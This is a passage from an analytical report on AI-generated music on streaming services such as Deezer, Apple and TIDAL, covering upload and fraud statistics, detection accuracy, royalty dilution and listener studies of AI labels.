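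AI's share of listening on Deezer rose from about 0.5% in November 2025 (Deezer, 2025) to "up to 3%" two months later, and Deezer has put it at 1–3% since. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) found no sustained rise in listening to match the rise in uploads. That is fair if 3% of listening is compared with 44% of uploads, but AI's share of listening at least doubled over the winter, though much of the increase may have come from bots.

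The Deezer and Apple percentages aren't quite comparable, because Deezer counts streams and Apple measures listening time. A bot that plays the first part of a song and moves on adds a full stream but little listening time, so fake listening would raise Deezer's percentage more than Apple's. Less data is available for the other large services. In a chart caption beside Resnikoff's article, Digital Music News described listening levels at Spotify and Tencent Music as similar to those at Deezer and Apple, but it gave no numbers.

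Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and it credits this policy for their low share of listening. That low share doesn't prove that people dislike AI music, because listeners are less likely to come across it. Apple's figure is a better test of demand, since Schmahl reported that Apple's labelling plans did not involve removing AI tracks from recommendations. AI tracks had an even lower share of listening on Apple than on Deezer, which suggests that demand for most of them is weak even without a policy like Deezer's.

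AI tracks can reach many people even if they account for a small share of listening. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that over 53,000 people moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, and that nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. People who switch services may not be typical, and one AI track among a thousand songs is enough to count. Still, this figure supports the coalition's case better than the upload figures do, because fans have little need for labels on tracks they will never hear, and more than half of these people had saved a track that a label would have identified as AI-generated.

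### What "up to 85%" means

Deezer's best-known statistic is that up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue.

Suppose Deezer had 10,000 streams in a month when both of its upper limits applied:

1. AI tracks had 3% of the streams, or 300.
2. Bots or other manipulation produced 85% of those, or 255.
3. Real listeners played AI tracks the other 45 times, which is 0.45% of all streams.
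4. At the average rate of 8%, Deezer would find 800 fraudulent streams in total.

On these numbers, AI tracks account for about a third of the fake listening on Deezer, and tracks that Deezer had not identified as fully AI-generated account for the rest. This estimate is rough because it combines a monthly maximum with a yearly average, but it means that fraud on Deezer would remain a large problem even if every AI track disappeared.

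Deezer said "up to" 85% because the percentage varied "depending on the month", as it explained in January 2026. The 85% is therefore the figure for the worst month, and the average for 2025 was lower. Deezer has been inconsistent with this wording. *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) left "up to" out of its summary, while its background notes still gave the 70% that Deezer had reported the previous autumn.

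Journalists have misreported the statistic in several ways:

- Ross (2026), in *Deezer says it has demonetised 85% of all AI-generated music*, applied it to tracks. Deezer had withheld payment for fake streams, and a track can have both fake and real ones.
- The Star's *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (2026) reported that Deezer had removed up to 85% of fraudulent AI streams, as though the rest of the fraud had gone unpunished.
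- The Next Web applied it to uploads, with a headline calling most of the AI music "fraud".

The Next Web's version resembles a claim Deezer does make, that the "primary purpose" of uploading AI tracks is fraud. The motive is plausible because bots that play one song a million times are easy to notice, and AI makes it cheap to spread those plays over thousands of songs.

But the 85% doesn't prove it. Deezer also reported in April that most of the AI tracks it receives each day are never streamed, even by bots. Some may be tracks that fraudsters haven't used yet. Others may come from hobbyists, or from people who upload hundreds of songs hoping one becomes popular. Deezer can identify fake plays, but that doesn't show why somebody uploaded a song with no plays.

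### How Deezer detects AI tracks

AI music generators leave small traces in their audio that people usually can't hear. These traces rarely occur in real recordings, so they are strong evidence of AI. They also differ between generators, so Deezer can identify which one made a track. In December 2024, Deezer applied for two patents on methods of finding these traces, and it has trained its detection system on 94 million songs, according to The Star.

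The detector recognises music from Suno, Udio and Riffusion. Deezer can add another generator if it has examples of that generator's music, and it reports progress on a more general method that doesn't need examples from each generator.

Deezer counts a track as fully AI-generated if someone created it entirely on a platform such as Suno. It doesn't usually tag AI-assisted tracks, which people make with some AI elements. The coalition's AI-Generated label also covers tracks by a human band with an AI lead vocal, so a count under its definition would be higher than Deezer's.

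Apple's and TIDAL's figures also cover only music made wholly with AI. None of the three services' figures measures how common AI-assisted recordings are, so the evidence of large numbers of AI tracks supports the case for only one of the coalition's two labels.

Deezer puts the detector's accuracy at 99.8%. It expects the detector to miss about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and to wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. On a day with 90,000 AI tracks and 95,000 others, that would mean about 180 misses and fewer than ten false alarms, too few to change the upload figures much.

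False alarms matter more when a service checks its whole catalogue. Ircam Amplify claims a false-positive rate below 0.02% for the detector TIDAL uses. TIDAL's percentages imply a catalogue of roughly 430 million tracks, so even at that rate the detector could wrongly flag up to 80,000 human recordings. TIDAL plans to delete the tracks it identifies as AI-generated.

Deezer shows its tag on whole albums to reduce the risk of errors. A tagged album has at least one fully AI-generated track, but it can also include human recordings.

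These error rates probably don't apply to audio altered to avoid detection. According to Michigan Public, Deezer's researchers acknowledged in 2025 that the tool could detect output from only certain generators, mainly those that produce finished audio directly, and that uploaders could get around it. Deezer also told the Guardian in December 2026 that uploaders could use software to remove the traces of AI from a track.

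Deezer was responding to a leaked report by one of the three major record companies. The company had found AI tracks with millions of plays and no AI label on Deezer, TIDAL, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube, according to *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026). They included music by Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue, AI artists that *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows* (Lee, 2026) described as well known. The record company rated Deezer the most consistent of the services, and Deezer expected a future update to catch the tracks it had missed. A missing label on the other services doesn't always mean that a detector failed, since Apple, for example, relies heavily on creators to declare their use of AI.

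Misses like these could distort the listening figures much more than the upload figures. One AI song with millions of plays adds almost nothing to a count of uploads, but it adds more to total listening than any number of tracks that nobody plays. Uploaders also have the most reason to disguise songs that earn money. AI's share of listening on Deezer is therefore probably higher than Deezer detects, though there is no good way to tell by how much.

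Deezer has a commercial interest in reporting alarming figures about AI uploads, because they help to sell the detector it has licensed to other companies since January 2026. Sacem, the French royalty society, has tested the detector, and Billboard uses it to identify AI tracks in its charts. Ircam Amplify also sells its detector, and TIDAL is using its ban to appeal to musicians. Even so, three services using different detectors report similar upload figures, so Deezer is unlikely to have greatly exaggerated its own. Deezer's fraud figures are less certain because they can't be checked against Apple's or TIDAL's numbers.

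### Spam and imitation

In September 2025 Spotify reported that it had removed over 75 million "spammy" tracks in a year, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to label AI artists with new ‘AI Persona’ badge*. This is not a count of AI music, because spam can also mean the same recording uploaded many times under different titles, or very short tracks meant to collect extra plays, neither of which requires AI.

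The scale of the removals also suggests that many of the tracks were not AI-generated. Spotify removed an average of about 205,000 tracks a day, more than Deezer received each day at the time, including both AI and human music. The total is more than five times the number of AI tracks that Deezer detected in 2025. The comparison is loose because Spotify may receive more music than Deezer and may have removed old tracks. Writers also tend to repeat the figure without its original date. Houghton's article on the leaked report, for example, placed the removals in October.

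Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, told Michigan Public that his team had wondered whether the AI tracks were a new niche genre or something that young listeners would switch to. By August 2025 they had found no sign of either, and Moussallam considered much of the material essentially spam.

Imitation of signed artists is a smaller problem by number. Sony Music has asked streaming services to take down more than 135,000 tracks that imitated its artists, about as many AI tracks as Deezer receives in a day and a half. By November 2026 TIDAL had removed over 65,000 AI tracks because they appeared to use another artist's name, equivalent to about 0.2% of the AI tracks in its catalogue.

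The number of AI tracks is a poor guide to the harm they cause, because most have no audience. But a fake song under a famous singer's name can reach people who are already searching for that singer.

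## How AI tracks could reduce record companies' income

Record companies argue that AI tracks dilute royalties. Streaming services divide a limited amount of money, so whatever goes to AI tracks can't go to other recordings. At current listening levels, the direct loss is probably well under 1% of streaming income, but it would become serious if AI music found a much larger audience.

### What executives have said

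This argument predates the AI labels. In April 2023 Lucian Grainge, the head of Universal, blamed AI for adding to a glut of poor content that made it harder for fans to find their favourite artists, according to Radio X's *UMG's Lucian Grainge Says Flood of AI Content Requires New Streaming Payment* (2023). He proposed a new payment system to address the problem.

IFPI has concentrated on fraud. In February 2025, WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, quoted IFPI's Melissa Morgia calling AI "the ultimate enabler" of streaming fraud, because it lets fraudsters operate at scale without attracting attention. A year later, IFPI's Victoria Oakley and the RIAA's Mitch Glazier wrote that generative AI had "industrialized" the fraud, according to Youbeat's *The Music Industry Just Proposed a Standard for Labeling AI Tracks* (2026). Oakley also used the word "dilutes" in IFPI's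 *Global Music Report* (2026), but about fake listening, not AI songs with real audiences. In the same report, IFPI asks governments to require labels on AI content to give consumers transparency, and it discusses fraud separately.

Grainge made a broader complaint to investors in October 2026. He said AI uploads were growing faster than the safeguards against them and reducing the value of real artists' work, according to Schlinger (2026) in *Lucian Grainge lobt Frank Briegmann vor internationalen Investoren*. He said services should never pay for unethically made AI tracks on the same basis as music with real and lasting demand. He also wanted to change the structure of Universal's deals with streaming services, according to the Dutch site Digimuziek's *Universal-baas heeft de blues ‘AI-slop vervuilt de hitlijsten’* (2026).

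Universal had been much less worried in March, when its chief digital officer, Michael Nash, told investors there was "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI strategy, Downtown, D2C, superfans, and more* (2026). Warner's head, Robert Kyncl, was similarly unworried in August, when he put AI tracks at 1–3% of listening on Deezer and their earnings at "a fraction of that", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music expects AI music deals to boost subscription streaming revenue* (2026).

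Nash and Grainge may both be right, since Nash was describing current revenue and Grainge was mostly worried about growth. Nash had a motive to reassure investors, but his statement was also inconvenient for Universal's lawsuit against Suno. Chamber of Progress, a technology lobbying group, called it an admission that undermined the lawsuit, according to AI Musicpreneur (2026). Because record companies want to minimise the harm when talking to shareholders and emphasise it in court, their figures are more useful than their descriptions of it.

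### How a service divides the royalty pool

Most services pay in proportion to streams:

payment for a recording = royalty pool × (streams of that recording ÷ all streams)

The pool comes mainly from subscriptions, so it doesn't grow when people listen more. An AI stream therefore reduces the payment for every other recording, even if the listener would otherwise have played nothing.

Suppose a service has a pool of $1,000,000 and 100 million streams in a month, and AI tracks account for 2% of the streams. These figures and the others in the table below are illustrative.

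1. AI tracks have 2 million streams and other recordings have 98 million.
2. If the service pays for every stream, AI tracks receive $20,000.
3. If the service removes 85% of the AI streams as fake, 300,000 AI streams remain, out of a new total of 98.3 million.
4. AI tracks then receive 300,000 ÷ 98.3 million of the pool, or $3,052.

The loss to other recordings equals whatever the AI tracks receive.

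| AI share of streams | AI streams removed as fake | Loss to other recordings | Loss as share of pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | $20,000 | 2.0% |
| 2% | 85% | $3,052 | 0.3% |
| 30% | None | $300,000 | 30.0% |
| 30% | 85% | $60,403 | 6.0% |
| 30% | 10% | $278,351 | 27.8% |

The last row is more realistic than the one above it. If AI tracks ever reached 30% of listening, the reason would probably be that many people liked them. Fraud controls, which remove streams played by bots, would then recover little of the income that record companies had lost.

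The 85% rows also assume that the service catches every fake stream. If it caught only half of them in the 2% case, the loss would rise from $3,052 to about $11,600.

Record companies earned just over $22 billion from streaming worldwide in 2025, according to IFPI. Nash estimated that real listeners give AI music less than 0.5% of their listening. If AI tracks took 0.5% of that revenue, record companies would lose about $110 million a year. By comparison, their streaming revenue grew by $1.6 billion in 2025.

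### Why proportional payment attracts bots

Suppose 100,000 subscribers each contribute $10 a month to the pool and play 1,000 songs. Each stream is then worth about one cent. A fraudster's bot account also contributes $10, but it plays 20,000 songs, which earn about $200. The extra $190 comes from everybody else's royalties.

In 2023, Grainge favoured switching to user-centric payment, which divides each subscriber's money only among the recordings that subscriber played. The bot account's songs could then earn no more than $10. If real listeners switched to AI music, only the musicians they used to listen to would lose income.

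According to Venable, a North Carolina musician pleaded guilty in 2026 to using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI songs billions of times, earning more than $8 million in royalties. A billion streams spread over 200,000 songs, for example, is only 5,000 plays per song.

Venable concludes that the harm comes from combining automated music with automated listening. The $8 million is about 0.04% of one year's worldwide streaming revenue, so it would take many such schemes to noticeably reduce a major record company's income.

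### Why unheard uploads cost almost nothing

Under the formula, AI tracks with no plays take nothing from the pool, however many are uploaded. In the example, an AI song with a million plays takes $10,000. The ninefold rise in daily AI uploads since early 2025, which Grainge used to illustrate the problem, therefore doesn't show how much income record companies lose.

Most AI tracks on Deezer and TIDAL go unplayed. The services have to store and scan these unplayed tracks, but record companies lose no royalties to them.

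Unheard tracks could still reduce record companies' income later if bots or people start to play them. The rise in uploads is therefore a reason to watch listening figures, but it is not evidence of a ninefold loss.

### What the income figures show so far

Nash supported his claim with figures for the ten AI acts that Billboard and the data company Luminate had identified as the most prominent of 2025. The most popular ranked 7,049th among artists worldwide. Together the ten had less than 0.015% of the streams of the top 50,000 artists in the United States. These figures are good evidence about known AI acts, but they exclude any that passed as human and predate the AI successes of 2026.

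Nash's other argument is weaker. Universal's market share slipped in early 2026, and Nash denied that AI was responsible. He pointed out that Universal's 2025 share was its highest since 2013, even though AI uploads were soaring, and called this "empirical disproof" of the idea, according to Ingham (2026), in *On… Universal, Spotify, Virgin, and the ‘leakage’ causing analyst discomfort*. But dilution affects all record companies, so Universal could gain on its rivals while they all lost money to AI. Even if the market figures counted AI tracks as a competitor, a 0.5% loss would only reduce a 30% share to 29.85%, which a single big album could easily offset.

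Universal's contracts also protect it. Nash said that services leave "pure AI-generated content" out of the total when they calculate Universal's share of streams. Grainge told staff in January that Universal negotiated such terms before large numbers of AI tracks arrived, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI music, superfans in 2026 memo* (2026).

Suppose Universal had 29.4 million of the 98 million non-AI streams in the example, and the service had removed no fakes. Universal would receive 29.4% of the pool, or $294,000, without the clause and 30%, or $300,000, with it. The extra $6,000 must come from the AI tracks' owners, the service itself, or record companies without the same clause. The contracts are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which. If the money comes from other record companies, independents could lose more to AI than Universal does, and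 IMPALA would have a good reason to want AI tracks out of the pool for everyone.

### Forecasts and results

Analysts and investors have been more pessimistic than the executives. In February 2026 analysts at Rothschild & Co Redburn argued that owners of music rights were particularly "exposed" to AI-generated content, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl tells WMG shareholders AI is music's next growth engine* (2026). Universal's shares fell about 30% between the start of the year and late October, and Digimuziek reported that investors feared AI music would take up a growing part of listening time.

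Despite this risk, Universal's subscription revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 19.2% higher than a year earlier, according to Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Universal Music wächst im dritten Quartal zweistellig*. Part of the increase came from buying Downtown, a music services company, but revenue rose 9.5% without it, according to Digimuziek. Universal's shares rose by about 15% when trading opened the morning after the results.

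Record companies' revenue could grow even while AI tracks dilute their share of royalties, because higher prices and more subscribers enlarge the pool. Worldwide subscription revenue grew by 8.8% in 2025. To cancel a year of growth at that rate, AI tracks would have to take about another 8% of royalties within the year. On Deezer, they account for at most 3% of streams, including fake streams.

Kyncl's forecast is the opposite of Redburn's. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl talks Suno, AI, the value of music and more*, he expects royalties to depend less on shares of streams and more on which existing works people use to generate new music. That would favour owners of famous recordings, such as Warner. His forecast is also a plan, since it depends on AI companies paying for licences and on services being able to trace which works contributed to a song.

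### Losses the formula leaves out

The formula shows how a service divides money after people have listened. AI music could also change what people listen to, how much record companies have to spend, and what terms they have to accept in negotiations.

**Recommendations, search and charts.** The best evidence comes from blues charts. Grainge said AI acts had up to five of the top ten albums in the blues charts of some large services, without clear labels. Digimuziek found four AI acts in the top 12 of Billboard's Blues Albums chart. One of them, Eddie Dalton, had spent ten weeks at number one with an album released in April. Digimuziek notes that the chart is small, so an act can reach the top with few sales.

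AI tracks can take a large part of a niche record company's income while barely changing a service's overall figures. Suppose a blues record company has 100,000 streams in the example, worth $1,000. If a fifth of those streams go to AI acts instead, the company loses $200, or 20% of its income, but AI's share of all streams on the service rises by only 0.02 percentage points. The chart positions show that AI acts can reach blues fans, but not how many plays human musicians lost as a result.

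AI seems well suited to background music for sleep or study, where people may not care who made it. The majors have less to lose here than companies that specialise in such music. Grainge has said that Universal isn't in the "functional music" industry, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge on AI, Spotify* (2026). If an AI track replaces another company's sleep track one for one, total streams stay the same and so does Universal's payment. It is plausible that AI tracks are replacing other background music, but the listening figures from Deezer and Apple don't separate background music from the rest, so they can't show how much has been replaced.

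**Policing imitation.** Removing imitations certainly costs record companies money, since Sony has asked services to take down more than 135,000 imitations of its artists. If each request took ten minutes of staff time (an invented figure), the total would be 22,500 hours, or about 12 people working for a year. Sony can afford that, but a small independent label with one often-imitated singer may have nobody to do the work.

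A service might fill playlists with cheap AI tracks to gain bargaining power, then demand better terms from record companies. Under strictly proportional payment, this wouldn't save it money, because it pays out the same pool whatever people play. To save money, it would have to own the tracks or pay lower royalties for them, and still be able to count their plays when calculating everyone else's share. Universal's clause on AI content blocks that for fully AI-generated tracks.

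The majors' position looks strong so far, though independents have less leverage. The majors had 80% of the recorded music market in the third quarter of 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Music streaming debates 2025 roundup*. Universal's artists made nearly half of the 900 songs with more than 100 million American streams last year. A streaming service could hardly do without them. Warner has recently negotiated a minimum payment that protects it if a service cuts its prices, according to Complete Music Update's *Warner Music's Robert Kyncl is betting the company on an AI future*. A company losing its leverage would struggle to get such terms.

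### What a label could change

An AI label affects income only if services or listeners act on it. Two tracks with the same number of streams earn the same under the formula, whatever icon is next to their titles.

The most direct approach is for a service to leave every track with the AI-Generated label out of the payment pool, as IMPALA wants. In the 2% example, where the service has already removed the fake streams, this would return at most $3,052 to other recordings. In the last row of the table, it would return $278,351. Excluding labelled tracks is therefore worth little to record companies now, but it would protect their income if AI songs became popular.

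AI labels could also make existing contracts easier to enforce, because Universal's clause works only if the service knows which tracks are AI. Grainge complained that nobody had clearly labelled the AI tracks on the blues charts. The AI-Generated label covers more than "pure AI-generated content", so services that used it to decide payment would exclude more music than Nash described.

But any penalty for labelled tracks would discourage uploaders from declaring AI use honestly. TIDAL stopped paying for wholly AI-generated tracks in July 2026, but it uses detection, so it doesn't have to rely on uploaders' honesty.

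A service could instead recommend labelled tracks less often or let listeners filter them out. Each AI stream avoided this way makes the remaining streams worth slightly more. If the listener plays a record company's song instead, that company also gains a stream.

If the service does nothing, the effect depends on whether listeners notice the icon and change what they play. Such a change could also reduce record companies' income, because their own artists use AI. For example, a singer who declared AI background strings could lose plays if listeners treated both icons as a warning.

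## Surveys and experiments on AI labels and listeners

The coalition's main claim is that fans want to know about AI in the music they hear. Surveys support this for songs made entirely by AI, but there is less evidence about songs made partly with it. In experiments, an AI label sometimes makes people like the same music less, so the labels could benefit the coalition's members as well as inform their fans.

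### The Deezer and Ipsos survey

The best-known evidence is a survey that Deezer commissioned from the research firm Ipsos. Between 6 and 10 October 2025, Ipsos questioned 9,000 adults online in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. They were aged 18 to 65, and about three-quarters of them used music streaming services. Wendel, who announced the results for Deezer, reported these answers about "100% AI-generated" music:

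| Answer | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It should be clearly labelled | Everyone | 80% |
| I would like to know if my service recommends it | Streaming users | 73% |
| It should earn lower payouts than human-made music | Everyone | 69% |
| I would listen at least once, out of curiosity | Streaming users | 66% |
| It should not be in the main charts with human-made songs | Everyone | 52% |
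| I would like to filter it out | Streaming users | 45% |
| I would skip it without listening | Streaming users | 40% |

The 80% is probably a little high. Ipsos began with a listening test that nearly everyone failed, and 52% of respondents felt uncomfortable about not being able to tell AI music from human music. That probably made them keener on labels. People also tend to agree with statements in surveys, especially when agreeing has no consequences for them. Deezer had an interest in the result because it was promoting itself as the only streaming service that tagged AI music. But these problems are unlikely to have raised the figure from below 50% to 80%, so it is fair to conclude that most people in these countries want labels on fully AI-generated songs.

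The survey is much weaker evidence for the coalition's actual labels, because Ipsos asked about music that is 100% AI-generated. The AI-Generated label also covers a human band with an AI singer, and Ipsos didn't ask about the kind of music that the AI-Assisted label covers. Someone could want to know that a machine made a whole song but not care about AI background strings.

People's answers about what they would do are also less certain than their answers about what they want. Among streaming users, 66% said they would listen out of curiosity and 40% said they would skip without listening, so at least 6% gave both answers. They may have meant that they would try one AI song and skip the rest, but it is risky to predict listening habits from answers like these.

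Most streaming users (58%) believed that their service had never recommended fully AI-generated music to them, and another 25% weren't sure. Many may have been wrong, since a year later Deezer found such tracks in the playlists of nearly 57% of people who moved to it from other services. A good argument for the coalition's project is that labels would tell people about AI-generated music that they don't realise they are hearing.

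Deezer's release combines the results for all eight countries and all ages, so it can't show whether Japanese and Brazilian listeners agree, or whether people in their twenties care less than people in their sixties. The survey also left out teenagers.

### What the 97% measured

Deezer's headline result was that 97% of respondents "couldn't tell the difference" between AI and human music. Ipsos played them three rock clips and asked which, if any, were completely AI-generated. Two were AI-generated and the third was from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

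O'Brien pointed out in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that respondents passed only if they classified all three tracks correctly. Someone who got two right counted among the 97%.

Respondents did much worse than chance on this test. A person who tossed a coin for each track would get all three right 12.5% of the time, so 87.5% of coin-tossers would also "fail". Coin-tossing would have produced about 1,125 passes, but only about 270 respondents (3%) passed.

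One possible explanation is that respondents assumed most music is human-made. If someone can't hear any difference and answers "AI" for one track in five, the chance of correctly identifying two AI tracks and one human track is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%, almost exactly the survey's result.

| How often a guesser answers "AI" | Chance of getting all three right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 6.3% |
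| 20% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 0.9% |

Alternatively, the AI tracks may have sounded more human than the real one. This happened with calm music in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), where 80% of listeners who weren't given labels thought the human piece was AI and 77% thought the AI piece was human. With upbeat music, 57% identified the pieces correctly. Deezer's release doesn't give results for each track, so we can't choose between the two explanations.

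The 97% figure exaggerates how helpless listeners are, but the basic finding holds up, and people who can't hear where a song came from need to be told. Even musical training doesn't help much. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) played 18 melodies to 71 people with musical training. They found only a very small link between who had composed a melody (AI, a human, or both together) and who the listeners thought had composed it.

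### Attitudes in other surveys

Surveys by academics suggest that people prefer human music but don't necessarily object to AI music. Jana Friedrichsen and two other economists surveyed 2,000 German-speaking people in 2018 and 2021, before most of them would have come across generative AI, and a majority had no aversion to AI-generated music. In more recent American research, 88% of consumers said they preferred human-made music in the abstract, according to the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026).

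*Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026), a small study, came closer to the coalition's two levels. Its 57 participants heard human, fully AI-generated and "co-created" tracks and gave their views on labelling. They generally supported disclosure and were cautiously open to humans and AI working together. They found the co-created tracks particularly hard to identify, which is a reason to label them. But 57 volunteers can't represent music fans worldwide, and their general support for disclosure doesn't show that they would support the coalition's two icons.

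### The same music under different labels

To measure what a label does, researchers play everyone the same recording and change only what they tell people about it, so any difference in the ratings must come from the label. He and Sun reviewed 18 studies of listeners and found mixed results. People often liked music less or thought it was lower quality when they believed it was AI, but several experiments found no difference, and at least one found that songs labelled as AI did better on one measure.

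The genre may explain some of this. In *AI composer bias*, Shank, Stefanik, Stuhlsatz and colleagues (2023) told people that a piece of electronic music was by either an AI or a human, and the label had no effect on how much they liked it. With classical music that sounded more human, people liked it less if they thought an AI had composed it. All the music was actually by humans. The study was also done before Suno and similar generators became popular, so it is useful mainly as a starting point.

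*Is there a “mind” behind the music?* (Wu and Holmes, 2026), the study that attracted the music industry's attention, is about "narrative listening", or imagining a story as music plays. In the main experiment, 300 American adults heard eight one-minute piano pieces. Four were by Beethoven, Mozart, Ravel and Ketelbey, and the AI program AIVA composed the other four using those pieces as models. The words "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI" appeared on the screen during each piece, and half of these labels were false.

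The table gives the results, including two measures from the study's supplement, *AI-Composed Music & Imagined Narratives*. All ratings are on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Measure | AI label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners imagined a story | 50% | 57% |
| How engaging the story was | 3.23 | 3.42 |
| General impression (enjoyable, moving and so on) | 3.50 | 3.66 |
| How much the music seemed to express something | 3.78 | 4.14 |

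The AI label lowered every measure, whoever had composed the piece. But the effects were small: engagement fell by about a sixth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings vary), and the label explained about 1% of the variation. The biggest difference was in how much the music seemed to express something. Wu and Holmes think this may be why people imagined fewer stories, since listeners look for a message if they think a person put one there.

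Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* reported these findings accurately but left out how small the differences were. The findings may also not apply to streaming services, because the pieces were synthesised piano music without singing, and a label in the middle of an otherwise empty screen is much harder to ignore than a small icon beside a title. In two earlier experiments, Wu and Holmes used longer descriptions of the composer instead of labels. The differences were in the same direction but mostly too small to rule out chance, and the researchers regard those experiments as preliminary.

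In *Moral echoes*, Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026) found no significant effect in an experiment using songs with vocals. They recruited 400 people in the United States and Britain to listen to three songs in Norwegian, which none of them understood. Half the participants read that the songs were by human musicians and the other half that they were by AI models. Each song also came with a description of good, bad or neutral behaviour by its creator.

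With neutral descriptions, people who thought the music was by AI liked it about 4 points less on a 100-point scale. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 points less to 2 points more, so this result doesn't rule out a penalty. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect about twice the size of Wu and Holmes's, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. The foreign lyrics may also have reduced any penalty, because people who can't follow the words have less reason to care who wrote them.

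The singing in this experiment would be awkward to label under the coalition's scheme because the researchers used AI voice-conversion software on every vocal, including those they attributed to human musicians.

*An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an experiment in Singapore in which all the pop songs were AI-generated but some were labelled as the work of a human. Listeners gave the songs with AI labels higher ratings for positive emotions such as happiness and awe. What appears to be the same experiment, as listed by He and Sun, had only 64 participants, so the result may not hold for other listeners. Still, it is evidence that people don't always dislike music with an AI label.

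Many of these experiments also tested information that the coalition's labels don't give. Shank and colleagues and Wu and Holmes told people about the composer, but the labels don't cover composition. One experiment described by He and Sun was about performance. Its 120 participants watched videos of classical piano music with identical sound, in which either a pianist appeared to play or the piano played by itself, supposedly controlled by AI. Participants liked the AI versions less and thought they were of lower quality. This is closer to the coalition's "key instrumental performance", but watching a piano play by itself is very different from seeing an icon.

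### An AI label compared with no label

Most of these experiments compared an AI label with a human one. The coalition has no label for human music, so listeners would see either an AI icon or nothing. This difference could matter, because a gap in ratings between the two labels might come from the human label raising ratings rather than the AI label lowering them.

In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), 178 participants heard music labelled as AI, labelled as a soundtrack, or not labelled. The average liking scores were 2.87 with the AI label, 2.89 with no label and 3.15 with the soundtrack label. The AI label made almost no difference, but the soundtrack label raised the score, perhaps because people associated the music with films and human composers.

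Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *When Music is Made by AI*, found a penalty for labelling songs as AI-made even without a human label for comparison. In 2024 they played AI and human songs to 1,248 German-speaking fans of pop or electronic dance music and told only some of them where the songs came from. Listeners who weren't told slightly preferred the AI songs. Learning that songs were AI-made left people less keen to hear them again and less willing to pay for them, mostly among pop listeners. Disclosure had no such effect in a separate experiment with 425 people that used only electronic dance music, much as Shank and colleagues had found for electronic music.

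The larger experiment is probably more relevant to the coalition's labels, because it used pop songs and measured what people would pay. But the economists' own summary, *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They’re Told It’s AI* (2026), doesn't give the size of the drop.

Listeners today have little reason to infer anything from a missing label. If most AI music were labelled, they would start to assume that unlabelled songs were human-made, and the choice would become more like the one between AI and human labels in the experiments. Undeclared AI songs would also benefit from that assumption.

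### Before and after pressing play

An AI label may put people off a song more before they hear it than after. *Liking Without Endorsing* (2026), by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe, found that people expected to enjoy AI music less than human music, but that the difference shrank once they had heard it. According to the University of Dayton, where Edelblum works, within 60 seconds listeners rated an AI song as highly as one labelled human-made.

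But people were still 15–25% less willing to replay AI songs, share them or explore the artist. Poe's explanation is that people like AI music but "don't want to be seen liking it". That may explain their reluctance to share a song, but not their reluctance to replay it in private. Edelblum and Poe also suggest that people feel torn between enjoying the song and disapproving of how it was made, which fits both findings.

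People see an icon beside the title at the point where Edelblum and Poe found the larger penalty. Someone choosing from search results sees it before hearing anything and may pick another song. When a service plays the next track automatically, the listener may already be enjoying the song before looking at the screen, if they look at all. The label could therefore reduce searches and replays while hardly affecting background listening.

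People might also complain about AI songs but keep playing them. Abel and Johnson, in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story with either an AI or a human label. Those who saw the AI label had a lower opinion of the story, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much to finish it. People may treat music differently, since Friedrichsen and colleagues did find lower willingness to pay. The best test would be to compare plays of the same songs on a streaming service with and without the icon.

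### Who gains if labels lower liking

If an AI label makes people like a song less, it helps whoever sells the alternatives, including most of the people and companies the coalition represents. In Friedrichsen and colleagues' experiment, AI songs had a slight advantage when listeners didn't know they were AI, and disclosure worked against them. A record company competing with AI songs has a commercial reason to want labels, even if it also believes fans deserve to know.

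The industry could have known about these findings before it acted, because Music Business Worldwide covered both Wu and Holmes's study and Friedrichsen and colleagues' work in May 2026, two months before the coalition announced its labels. The coverage doesn't show that the research influenced anyone's decision. The Human Artistry Campaign had been asking for labels since 2023, and people in the music business could have suspected that fans prefer human artists without reading any research.

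Record companies gain from AI labels only if people can easily find human music and choose to play it. Friedrichsen and colleagues warn that if listeners found little except labelled AI music on streaming services, they might pay less for their subscriptions and the royalty pool could shrink.

Record companies also have artists who use AI, and a penalty would affect them too. The RIAA's Mitch Glazier doesn't seem to expect one. He told the Wall Street Journal that many fans don't mind AI music if they know whether a human took part. According to Music Business Worldwide, he also said that artists should be free to use AI and that transparency is "the best way to have it both ways". His view fits the finding that 66% of streaming users would try a fully AI-generated song, though 45% would filter such songs out. His argument works only if the AI-Assisted label does little or no harm to the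 artists who use it.

### Why an artist might not declare AI

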